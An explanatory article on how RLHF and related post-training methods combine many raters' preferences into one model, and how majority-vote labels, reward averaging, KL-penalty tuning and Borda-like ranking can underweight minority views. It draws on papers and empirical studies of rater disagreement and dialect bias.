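# Protecting minority views when majority preferences train a single shared model

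## How do many people's preferences train one model?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, generate text one small piece at a time. A developer first trains the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, teaches the model to use language, but a pretrained model will continue insulting text as readily as helpful text. A later stage, called post-training, turns it into an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps a certain tone. Post-training requires a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and one main way has been to have people read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer.

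Some people want a firm recommendation from a model while others want a list of options, and a joke that amuses one reader can offend another. Yet a developer usually trains one model for everybody, so these preferences have to be combined into a single standard. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, most familiarly in elections. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, and argues that a developer who fits one score to conflicting judgments has aggregated preferences much as a vote does, whether or not anybody chose the voting rule. The worry is that this aggregation tends to favor the largest group.

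### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, trace its early uses to control problems, in which researchers wanted an artificial agent to perform complex behavior that nobody could easily write down as a formula. Researchers then applied it to language models, asking people to choose at first among four completions of a text and later between two. The reward in a control problem usually comes with a definite notion of success, such as using the least energy, but a reward fitted to people's preferences does not. Lambert and colleagues therefore hold whoever builds the application responsible for saying whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them.

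RLHF begins by collecting comparisons from raters, people whose judgments of model outputs serve as training data. All the raters together make up the rater pool. Each rater sees a prompt (a user's message, or a conversation so far) and two candidate responses, and marks the better one. If raters rank several responses at once, the developer can break each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four yields six comparisons. The resulting preference data is a list of records, each containing a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. In the standard formulation, the records don't identify the rater.

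Raters only ever see a tiny fraction of the responses a model could give. The next step is therefore to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, including for responses that no rater has read. To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Writing r(y) for the score of response y:

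P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%. A lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences matter, so adding ten to every score would change nothing. Training adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as possible under this formula. In practice that means minimizing the sum, over all records, of

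log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

A record in which the winner already leads by 2 adds about 0.13 to the sum. If the winner trails by 2, the record adds about 2.13, so the wrongly ordered pairs account for most of the change in the scores.

Suppose 100 raters compare y with y′ and 70 of them choose y. If the reward model is free to give each response any score, the best fit scores y higher than y′ by log(70/30), or about 0.85. The formula was designed for something like a single judge whose choices vary and who would pick y seven times in ten. But it gives the same result when 70 people firmly prefer y and 30 people just as firmly prefer y′. "Pooling" here means treating all raters' choices as if they came from one person with one set of preferences. According to Halpern and colleagues, this assumes that raters are interchangeable and that their conflicts are noise around a shared truth.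 They also acknowledge that the method has worked well on tasks where raters mostly agree. The assumption is reasonable when the question is whether a summary leaves out the main point, but much less so when the question is how to raise children.

The raters can also differ from the eventual users. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model has to generalize from the responses it was fitted on to new responses, from the chosen prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a broader population. A group can therefore be outnumbered among the raters but not among the users. Better sampling would fix that, but it would not help a group that is a minority among the users too.

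### Tuning the policy, and the penalty that holds it back

The last step of RLHF trains the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. A policy is a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable.

Left unchecked, this goes wrong. The reward model is only an estimate from limited data, and hard enough tuning will find odd text that scores well and that no rater would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which is typically the pretrained model after some training on example answers. With π for the tuned policy and π₀ for the starting one, the quantity to maximize is

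average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For one prompt it is the sum over responses of π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they separate. The number β sets how hard the reward pulls against the penalty. (That is the convention of Halpern and colleagues. Many other papers use β for the weight on the penalty itself, so that a large β there keeps the policy close to home.)

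If nothing else constrains the policy, the best solution has a simple form:

π(y) is proportional to π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y))

So the odds between two responses are their starting odds multiplied by exp(β × the difference in reward). If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the better-scored response ends up with 73% of the probability the two share at β = 1, and over 99% at β = 5. If the better-scored response instead starts with 10% against its rival's 90%, it rises only to 23% at β = 1, but to 94% at β = 5. Halpern and colleagues conclude that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy, because a small difference in score can shift a lot of probability.

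A popular variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. If the best policy for a given reward has the form above, then the reward of a response equals (1/β) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which depends only on differences in reward. This gives a formula for the raters' choices in terms of the policy's own probabilities, so the developer can fit the policy directly to the preference data. DPO makes training simpler, but it uses the same raters' choices and still assumes that they could all have come from one person.

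### Written principles and automatic checks

By 2026, human comparisons are still used, but as one input among several. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection", safety evaluation, and adversarial testing. It also says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in Claude's constitution, a long statement of principles that Anthropic wrote for the model.

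A written set of principles can take over part of the raters' job. In the method Anthropic described in 2023, a model first criticized and revised its own responses using such principles. Then, during reinforcement learning, AI judgments based on those principles replaced human feedback in choosing the less harmful output. Anthropic has since expanded the practice. When it published a new constitution in January 2026, it reported using the document at various stages of training and having Claude produce several kinds of training data from it, including rankings of possible responses.

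*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) used a small-scale version of the procedure above, with a single AI model replacing the pool of raters. Three openly available models each separately generated candidate responses, scored them on a list of behavioral criteria and ranked them under a constitution. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a weighted sum of the criteria, to predict the rankings. Data of this kind contain no disagreement between raters. Either the people who write the principles settle any disagreement among people beforehand, or the model settles it when applying them.

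In mathematics and programming, developers can often reward a model without relying on people's opinions. A program checks whether the answer is right or whether the code passes its tests, and the result serves as the reward. Outvoting is mostly not an issue where such a check exists, but none exists for advice, humor, politics or religion. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar distinction between domains with objective success criteria and those where no single answer is morally correct for everyone.

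The majority can therefore also gain weight through whoever supplies or approves the principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution moves the aggregation problem up one level, since people must choose which principles to include and use discretion when they conflict. The groups involved are small and their membership is partly public. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell as its primary author and credits Joe Carlsmith with writing significant parts. Others inside and outside the company contributed, as did several Claude models, and Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts.

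OpenAI's corresponding document is the Model Spec. Any employee may propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a cross-functional group approves the final version. OpenAI reports that real consensus is often possible once the contributors write down the tradeoffs precisely. But the contributors are colleagues at one company, so their agreement is weak evidence of agreement among users. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a separate survey in which the company consulted over 1,000 members of the public. The Spec keeps changing. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

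Users can change some of a shared model's behavior. In March 2026, OpenAI described the Spec as separating hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults, which apply until a user or developer asks for something else. Someone who dislikes the default tone, for example, can request another. This only partly helps people whose preferences were outvoted. They can't change the hard rules, and to change a default they have to know that an alternative exists and ask for it, while people who prefer the default get it without asking.

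### Who counts as a minority

The word "minority" has three senses in this subject, and they come apart in practice.

In everyday speech, a minority is usually a demographic group, such as the speakers of a regional dialect or the followers of a small religion. Belonging to a small group does not in itself mean disagreeing with the other people whose preferences are pooled. Members of these groups will mostly want what everyone else wants when they judge a recipe conversion or a bug fix, so pooling does not disadvantage them there.

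A minority view can also be the less common of two preferences on a single question, whether or not the raters who hold it share a demographic group. If most raters prefer longer answers, those who prefer shorter ones may have nothing else in common, and many of them will be in the majority on the next question.

A persistent minority is a group that loses on most questions. It deserves separate treatment because the same number of losses can be spread evenly or fall on one group. Suppose 100 raters answer 100 questions and each question splits them 70 to 30, for a total of 3,000 individual losses. If the dissenters change at random from one question to the next, each rater loses about 30 times, which many people might accept in order to share a model. If the same 30 people dissent every time, they lose on all 100 questions and the other 70 never lose.

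Pooled preference data cannot distinguish these two situations, because every question shows the same 70–30 split in both. To find a persistent minority, a developer needs to compare each rater's choices across many questions, but the records described earlier don't include which rater made which choice.

### A pool of 70 and 30

An invented example makes the remedies easier to compare. A rater pool contains 70 people in group M and 30 in group N. The groups could be demographic or just made up of people who tend to judge alike. A user writes that an elderly parent can no longer live alone and asks what the family should do. The model has three candidate responses. Response A recommends a good care home. Response B urges the family to take the parent in. Response C compares the two options and asks about money, health and the parent's own wishes. Some raters in both groups find C useful,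 and others find it evasive.

Each rater approves or disapproves of each response separately, and may approve of more than one:

| Response | Approval in M (70 raters) | Approval in N (30 raters) | Approval in the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 66% |
| B | 5% | 95% | 32% |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The last column weights each group by its size. For A that is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%. (Five percent of 70 people is three and a half, so it is best to read the rates as probabilities and not as head counts.)

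Approvals provide different information from the comparisons that RLHF normally uses. A rater who approves of both A and C might prefer either, so the table does not show which would win a direct comparison. The table also covers only one prompt, so it cannot show whether N is a persistent minority or lost only this once. A wins a plain count of approvals, six points ahead of C, although only 10% of N approves of A.

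## How does majority-weighted training erase or penalize a minority view?

Suppose raters now compare A and B directly, and all 70 members of M choose A while all 30 members of N choose B. The developer has recorded 30 choices for the minority view, yet the finished model may almost never advise taking the parent in. N's preference can lose weight when the developer prepares the labels, when the reward model averages them, and when tuning turns A's higher score into a higher probability of answering A. The data also don't show how much each rater cares, which hurts a minority with strong preferences.

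### Majority-vote labels delete dissent

Developers often ask several people to judge the same pair and then keep only the most common answer. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects do this deliberately, treating disagreement between raters as noise. In the example, the remaining record shows only that A beat B, just as it would if the raters had been unanimous or had split 51 to 49. Once the developer has discarded the individual choices, no later step can restore N's view, because the data no longer show that anyone disagreed.

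Majority labels also overstate the majority's lead. A reward model fitted to the 100 individual choices puts A ahead by about 0.85. If majority labels instead record A as the winner every time, a wider gap always fits better, so the gap grows until something else in training stops it, such as the other comparisons the model has to fit.

*Hidden Consensus* (2026) treats aggregation as a decision about which interpretations reach the learning system. It cites Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021), who found that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups. A group that is outnumbered on every item can be outvoted on every item, which would leave none of its views in a data set of majority labels.

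The case for majority labels is that people misread questions, click carelessly and answer without having an opinion, and there is evidence that they do. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF data sets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. So some recorded dissent is probably not a minority view. But the finding also counts against majority labels, because nearly one verdict in five depended on the inconsistent raters. Asking the same people again would help distinguish careless dissent from considered dissent, because a rater with a real minority view should usually give the same answer twice. A majority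 vote discards both, and a platform that scores raters by their agreement with others gives them a reason not to dissent.

### The reward model fits an average of the groups

If the developer keeps every individual choice, N's dissent stays in the data. But the reward model still gives each response only one score, and the training loss determines how conflicting choices combine into that score.

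Write η(u) for group u's share of the recorded choices, and p(u) for the chance that a member of u picks A over B. The share of all records in which A wins is then

p̄ = sum over groups of η(u) × p(u)

Let q be the chance that the reward model assigns to A winning. The average loss per record, known as the cross-entropy, is

−p̄ × log(q) − (1 − p̄) × log(1 − q)

Setting its derivative with respect to q to zero gives p̄/q = (1 − p̄)/(1 − q), which holds only when q = p̄. The best fit is therefore the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by size. In the example, this is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The loss depends on the groups' preferences only through this average. If M picked A 85% of the time and N picked it 35% of the time, the average would still be 0.7, so the reward model would be the same.

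*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives this averaging and uses it to prove a lower bound on how badly a pooled reward model fits a given group. The paper measures the distance between two groups by total variation, which for a single pair of responses is the difference between the groups' chances of picking A. M and N are at distance 1, the maximum. The pooled rate of 0.7 is 0.7 from N's rate and 0.3 from M's. With two groups, the distance between the pooled rate and group u's rate is always (1 − η(u)) times the distance between the groups, so the pooled rate is further from the smaller group's rate.

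Their Lemma 1 carries this over to the reward model's parameters. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of numerical features of the response. Let φ be the weights that fit the pooled choices, and φ(u) the weights that would fit group u alone. Then

‖φ − φ(u)‖ ≥ ε × (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

Here D is an upper limit on the length of the feature vectors. Moving the weights by one unit changes a choice probability by at most 4D, so a gap in probability requires a gap in the weights at least 1/(4D) times as large. The term ε measures how distinctive group u is. It equals the distance from u to some comparison group, minus the largest distance from any other group to that comparison group. With only M and N, ε is the distance between them, so the bound is 0.7/(4D) for N and 0.3/(4D) for M. (Strictly, no finite score gives a choice probability of exactly 1, so "all" should read "nearly all".) With more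 groups, the lemma requires ε to be positive, and it gives no guarantee about a group whose views fall in the middle.

Theorem 1 extends the bound to the policy. The alignment gap for group u is the value of a policy tuned for u alone minus the value of the shared policy, where u's own reward function, less the penalty, supplies both values. Writing w for the weight on the KL penalty (1/β in the formula given earlier), the theorem is

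alignment gap ≥ λ × ε × (1 − η(u)) / (64 × w² × L × D²)

λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix, and it is positive only if the responses vary along every direction of the features. L is a further constant from the proof. A heavier penalty lowers the bound, since it holds both policies near the same starting point. The published proof sketch runs through the square of the difference in reward, which on its own would put a square on ε × (1 − η(u)) as well, so the direction of the result is safer than its exact form.

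This impossibility result, as Chakraborty and colleagues call it, shows that a single pooled reward always leaves a distinctive group with some gap. That is less damning than it sounds, because no shared policy of any kind can be ideal for both M and N when they want opposite things. The more useful finding is that the guaranteed gap is larger for smaller groups, though the effect is moderate in the formula. Shrinking a group from half of the pool to one eleventh raises 1 − η(u) from 0.5 to 0.91, so the bound less than doubles.

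Their experiments show a steeper decline. The researchers used the language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different written preferences. They then trained one reward model on the pooled choices, varied the ratio between the groups, and measured how often the model predicted each group's choices correctly.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority | Average of the two |
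|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority occurs by the time the majority outnumbers it 2:1. At that ratio, the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would, and going to 10:1 lowers accuracy by only another seven points. Accuracy for the majority rises about five points over the whole range. A developer could easily miss the minority's loss, because overall accuracy on a test set with the same 10:1 mix as the training data would be about 69%, no lower than when the groups were equal.

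Majority-weighted training can also make the finished policy worse for the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues tuned a policy for each of three pairs of opposed groups and had GPT-4 compare its answers with the original model's. Judged by the preferences of the group that became the minority, the tuned policy won 52–54% of comparisons when the groups were equal in size and 45–46% when that group was outnumbered 10 to 1. A rate below 50% would mean that the original model served the group better. Each test used only 50 prompts, so the results below 50% could be due to chance, although the win rate fell in all three pairs.

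In a smaller test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80% of the preference data favored film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favored short ones. After training, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. The majority cared little about length, so short, positive reviews would have suited both groups. Training on pooled preferences can therefore leave a minority's preference unmet even when the majority has no objection to it.

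Careless raters cannot explain every case of this pattern. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) compared pooled training with a method that separates the preference patterns while learning the reward, in a controlled setting without noise. Pooling reached 46.9% accuracy overall, with a gap of 15.9 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups. Separating the patterns raised overall accuracy to 67.9% and cut the gap to 9.6 points. Pooling's lower overall accuracy means that the majority's gain from it did not make up for what the others lost.

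Small losses can also add up for one person. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user whose preferences on formality, level of detail and communication style are all in the minority, so the model is wrong for them on all three. Members of a persistent minority are in this position on most questions.

### Tuning widens the majority's lead

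What the policy does with A's lead of 0.847 depends on the weight w on the KL penalty. If the starting policy is equally likely to give either response, the odds of A against B after tuning are exp(0.847/w), which is the same as (70/30) raised to the power 1/w. Leaving C aside:

| Weight on the penalty | Chance of A | Chance of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

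At a penalty weight of 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split. At 0.1, it gives N's answer about once in 4,800 attempts, even though the raters' views haven't changed and the reward model has made no error. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the tuned policy virtually disregards the minority's preference. They point out that without any penalty, even a 51–49 split causes collapse, because the policy that maximizes average reward always gives the higher-scoring response.

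Because tuning multiplies the starting odds, a lopsided starting policy can also outweigh the raters' preferences. If the starting policy gives B 90% of the time, then at a weight of 1 the tuned policy gives A only 21% of the time, although 70% of raters prefer A. This error can favor either side and does not depend on how many people hold a view. Xiao and colleagues show that it persists even when the reward model is perfect, and when the developer replaces the KL divergence with other measures in the same mathematical family. They propose a different penalty that makes the policy reproduce the reward model's preferences.

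To measure how lopsided real starting policies are, they sampled pairs of responses from two openly available models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. In many pairs, the starting policy gave one response nearly all of the probability that the two shared, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. Length may be part of the cause, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word pieces, which shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. But a view that takes many words to express can also be worded in many ways, so a tiny probability for one long text does not show that the model rarely expresses the view.

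The table above assumes that the scores are accurate, so it does not predict the behavior of every model trained with a low penalty weight. Xiao and colleagues note that learned rewards are usually inaccurate, partly because reward models overfit their training data, and that the weight may then correct the scale of the scores. If the differences between scores are too small, a weight below 1 can bring the policy closer to the raters' split. A 70–30 mixture is also not always desirable, and Xiao and colleagues call for it only on prompts that have no single correct answer and depend on opinion or preference.

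### A choice does not record how much a rater cares

So far every member of a group has made the same choice. Now let the raters waver, so that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model of their own. A member of M values A above B by 1.5 units of utility, a number standing for how good a response is for that person. A member of N values B above A by 4 units. Members of M then choose A about 82% of the time, and members of N choose it about 2% of the time. The pooled rate for A is

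0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.58

So A wins, even though B has the higher average utility. Choosing A over B adds 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 per person in the pool through M's gain, but subtracts 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 through N's loss.

This happens because the logistic function is steep near zero and nearly flat far from it. Once a member of N is 98% likely to choose B, caring more can raise that chance by at most two percentage points. Doubling N's strength of feeling from 4 units to 8 would lower the pooled rate for A only from 57.8% to 57.2%, and no further increase could bring it below 57%. Each rater makes only one choice per comparison, regardless of how much is at stake.

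More data of the same kind would not solve this. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce identical choice rates while differing in which response has the higher average utility. For instance, a 50–50 split can come from raters who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing preferences. Under certain conditions, collecting two comparisons from each rater and recording that they came from the same person is enough to tell such populations apart. The time a rater takes to choose may also provide some information. The argument assumes that utility can be compared between people, which many economists and philosophers dispute. Someone who rejects such comparisons will not accept that B was the better choice.

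### Why RLHF behaves like the Borda count

With only two responses, pooled training ranks the more popular one higher. Halpern and colleagues show that with three or more, it ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative from the candidates. The resulting ranking does not simply follow the majority.

The proof is short. At the best fit, the reward model's predictions for each response have to match the data on average, so

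Borda score of y = average over alternatives z of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. This result assumes that each response's reward can be set independently. Practical reward models share parameters across responses, and Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which such a model ranks a response below one that every rater likes less.

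The Borda count can help a minority, if there is a compromise to be had. Take these rankings, which are compatible with the approval rates in the running example:

| Raters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 from M | A | C | B |
| 15 from M | C | A | B |
| 15 from N | B | C | A |
| 15 from N | C | B | A |

A beats C by 55 to 45 and B by 70 to 30, while C beats B by 85 to 15. A's Borda score is the average of 55% and 70%, or 62.5%, and C's is the average of 45% and 85%, or 65%. Pooled training on individual choices therefore ranks C, the comparison of options, first, ahead of A, the care home, and every member of N prefers that outcome. If the developer first reduces each pair to a majority label, A wins, because training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Many developers would regard that step as cleaning the data,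 but it changes the resulting model even though the raters and their opinions stay the same.

This help is fragile because the Borda score depends on which alternatives are among the candidates, and a language model tends to generate many versions of its most likely answers. Suppose the candidates include three versions of A that raters find equally good, along with one B and one C. Each version of A then scores 56.25% and C scores 55%, so A wins after all. Halpern and colleagues report that in standard reward learning generally, adding near-duplicates can change the scores of other responses.

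### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how far such training can fall short of the best average utility. They define distortion as the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, in the worst case over possible populations, so a distortion of 1 is perfect. Every utility lies between 0 and 1, and each rater chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which a parameter s sets how sharply choices follow utilities. At s = 5, a rater who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

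Some loss is unavoidable. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many candidate responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is about 2.5 at s = 5. The proof uses a small group with strong preferences. For example, let 20% of people value one response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value that response at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At s = 5 every comparison comes out at almost exactly 50–50, because the firm choices of the few cancel the hesitant choices of the many. Yet the special response has an average utility of about 0.20 and every other response has 0.08. No rule that sees only the comparisons can find it except by luck.

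RLHF has worse bounds. Without a KL penalty, its distortion is above that minimum and at most the minimum squared, or about 6.4 at s = 5. For large s, its distortion is at least about s, twice the minimum. If the policy also has to stay near its starting point, the worst-case distortion grows exponentially with s, and it can be unbounded when the developer samples the two responses in a pair in a correlated way.

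Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not score each response. In this method, training is a game between two policies, and a policy wins a round if raters prefer its response. The goal is to find a policy that no rival can beat on average. The method's distortion equals the unavoidable minimum, with or without a constraint on distance from the starting policy.

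That guarantee is about average utility, and it does not protect minorities as such. When one response beats every other by majority, unconstrained Nash learning gives that response every time. It would always give A in the 70–30 case, in the case where N cares more, and with the rankings above, where RLHF would have favored C. In the worst case for RLHF under a constraint, the majority loses instead. Suppose a large majority likes response Z best and likes X a little, while a tiny minority likes only Y. Most comparisons involving X or Y are against Z. The majority rejects X slightly less strongly than Y in these comparisons, but the minority's firm choices of Y over Z outweigh that difference, so Y gets a higher score than X. The starting policy almost never produces Z, and the constraint keeps it that way, so tuning moves nearly all the probability to Y.

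These are all worst cases over invented populations, so they do not measure how much a typical model loses. The question is also still disputed. A 2026 follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues is subtitled "RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner".

### Is pooling just a fair count?

A defender of pooling can reply that the method treats everyone alike because each choice counts once. When people disagree, the smaller side loses, as in any vote.

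Whether this reply works depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities. If raters only extend the designers' own judgment, the complaint that they are unrepresentative is irrelevant. If they supply evidence that the designers lack, an unrepresentative pool can leave some of that evidence out. In the third model, raters have authority of their own, as a kind of "mini-legislature" that stands in for the community. The fair-count reply fits this third model, but the raters' authority comes from being chosen at random in an appropriate way. A pool recruited through data work platforms does not obviously meet that condition, and raters who judge more pairs have more votes.

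If the pool does qualify, the reply applies to the averaging in the reward model, where 70 choices outweigh 30. It also applies to the neglect of strong feelings, if one accepts that a vote should count the same however much the voter cares. Many people accept this in elections, partly because nobody can check whether voters who claim to care more really do.

It does much less for majority-vote labels. The reward model uses each comparison to score thousands of other responses, so a label that records a 51–49 split as unanimous gives the 49% no weight in any of those scores, even though majority rule may be a fair way to settle a single question.

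The reply does not cover the amplification during tuning. The penalty weight, which the raters did not vote on, can change which answer wins even when the votes stay the same. With a starting policy that favors B nine to one, the tuned model gives A only 21% of the time at a weight of 1 and more than 99% of the time at a weight of 0.1. A defender could still say that A ought to win outright, as in a winner-take-all election, and that the 99.98% is therefore no distortion, but the winner of such an election should depend on the votes alone.

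## How much is lost when real raters disagree?

Formulas, invented populations and simulated raters can show how pooling preferences might hurt a minority. Studies of real raters show that disagreement is common and that trained models fit some people worse than others, but it is much less clear from these studies how much of the uneven fit comes from majority weighting.

### How often do raters disagree, and about what?

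Many public preference data sets contain one judgment per pair, or a single label merged from several. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the individual judgments behind two data sets that were first released with only merged labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four raters. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each judged by three to five raters who scored both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. HelpSteer2's makers dropped the pairs with the most disagreement before publishing it.

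The researchers counted a pair as diverging when raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this count, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 diverged. Raters had strong preferences in both directions on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2.

To find out why, three of the researchers read 50 diverging pairs from each data set and recorded the likely causes. A pair could have several:

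| Likely cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

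The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and not rater error. The table only partly supports this, because they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the raters, and none of their categories covers careless clicks. The two responses in a pair often differ in length, so a disagreement caused by a careless click could be attributed to length. Most of the causes are also matters of style, so the table is better evidence for minority views than for persistent minorities.

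Reward models' scores mostly don't reflect these disagreements. The researchers trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's merged labels to predict the five-point scores. On new pairs where raters agreed, its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points on average. Where some raters strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other, the average difference was still 1.34 points, well above the 0.86 points for pairs that most raters had called a tie.

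Training on every individual judgment did not solve the problem, although in theory a split among raters should shrink the preferred response's lead. A likely reason is that a reward model has to score pairs it has never seen, and it can shrink the lead only if it has learned what people tend to disagree about. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore trained reward models to predict a distribution of scores for each response. These models were better at distinguishing pairs that raters disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

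### Do models fit some groups worse than others?

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on African American Language, a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada. They took 1,843 examples from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, each containing a prompt, a better response and a worse one, and converted them into African American Language using rules that speakers had checked. Every model picked the better response less often after the conversion, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When a user asked for a partner's phone PIN, one model correctly scored a refusal higher than a response giving out the PIN, but it reversed that ranking when the question was in African American Language.

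The models also scored the mainstream version of a response above the converted version. Awkward conversions may explain some of this, since speakers had rated the naturalness of one set of rules at only 3 out of 5. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, the results were mixed: six models significantly favored mainstream English, while nine favored African American Language. (These texts came without prompts, which reward models normally expect, so this test has its own weakness.)

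The four-point drop is a difference in quality of service. It does not show that a majority outvoted speakers of the dialect, because the researchers kept the original labels for the converted texts and did not ask those speakers which responses they preferred. Prejudice among raters or a shortage of pretraining text in the dialect could cause the drop.

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven openly available reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions. Elle turned the scores into a distribution of opinion and compared it with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Elle made a similar comparison using PRISM, a data set in which 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses. On PRISM, the choice of reward model affected similarity more than the choice of group did. Similarity to all respondents ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 depending on the model,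 where 1 is a perfect match.

The seven models nevertheless tended to rank the survey's groups in the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They fitted people from the American South with less formal education best, and did worse for some religious groups and for people with more extreme politics. Part of this may be arithmetic, because a reward model with weak preferences spreads its distribution over all the answers, which puts it closer to a divided group than to one whose members mostly agree. Telling the models which group to answer for hardly improved the fit.

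*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) breaks PRISM down by country. A general reward model predicted the choices of Mexican raters 51.6% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and those of South African raters 64.1% of the time. Further training on each country's own data raised average accuracy across seven countries from 58.6% to 62.1%, although accuracy rose nine points for Mexico and fell two for South Africa. The researchers treat American and British opinion as the majority, so all seven countries count as minorities. Being outnumbered therefore cannot by itself explain why the model fitted some of them much better than others.

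### Do language models vary less than people do?

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the largest comparison of finished language models with people. Its survey covered 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four responses to each.

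For most prompts, three of the responses differed along one of two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression. The fourth response was the default answer of Llama 3.3, an openly available model. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts freely and used another model, GPT-4o, to place the answers on the two scales.

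People's preferences varied widely within every country, and the distributions were similar across countries. Almost all of the models' answers in English expressed secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

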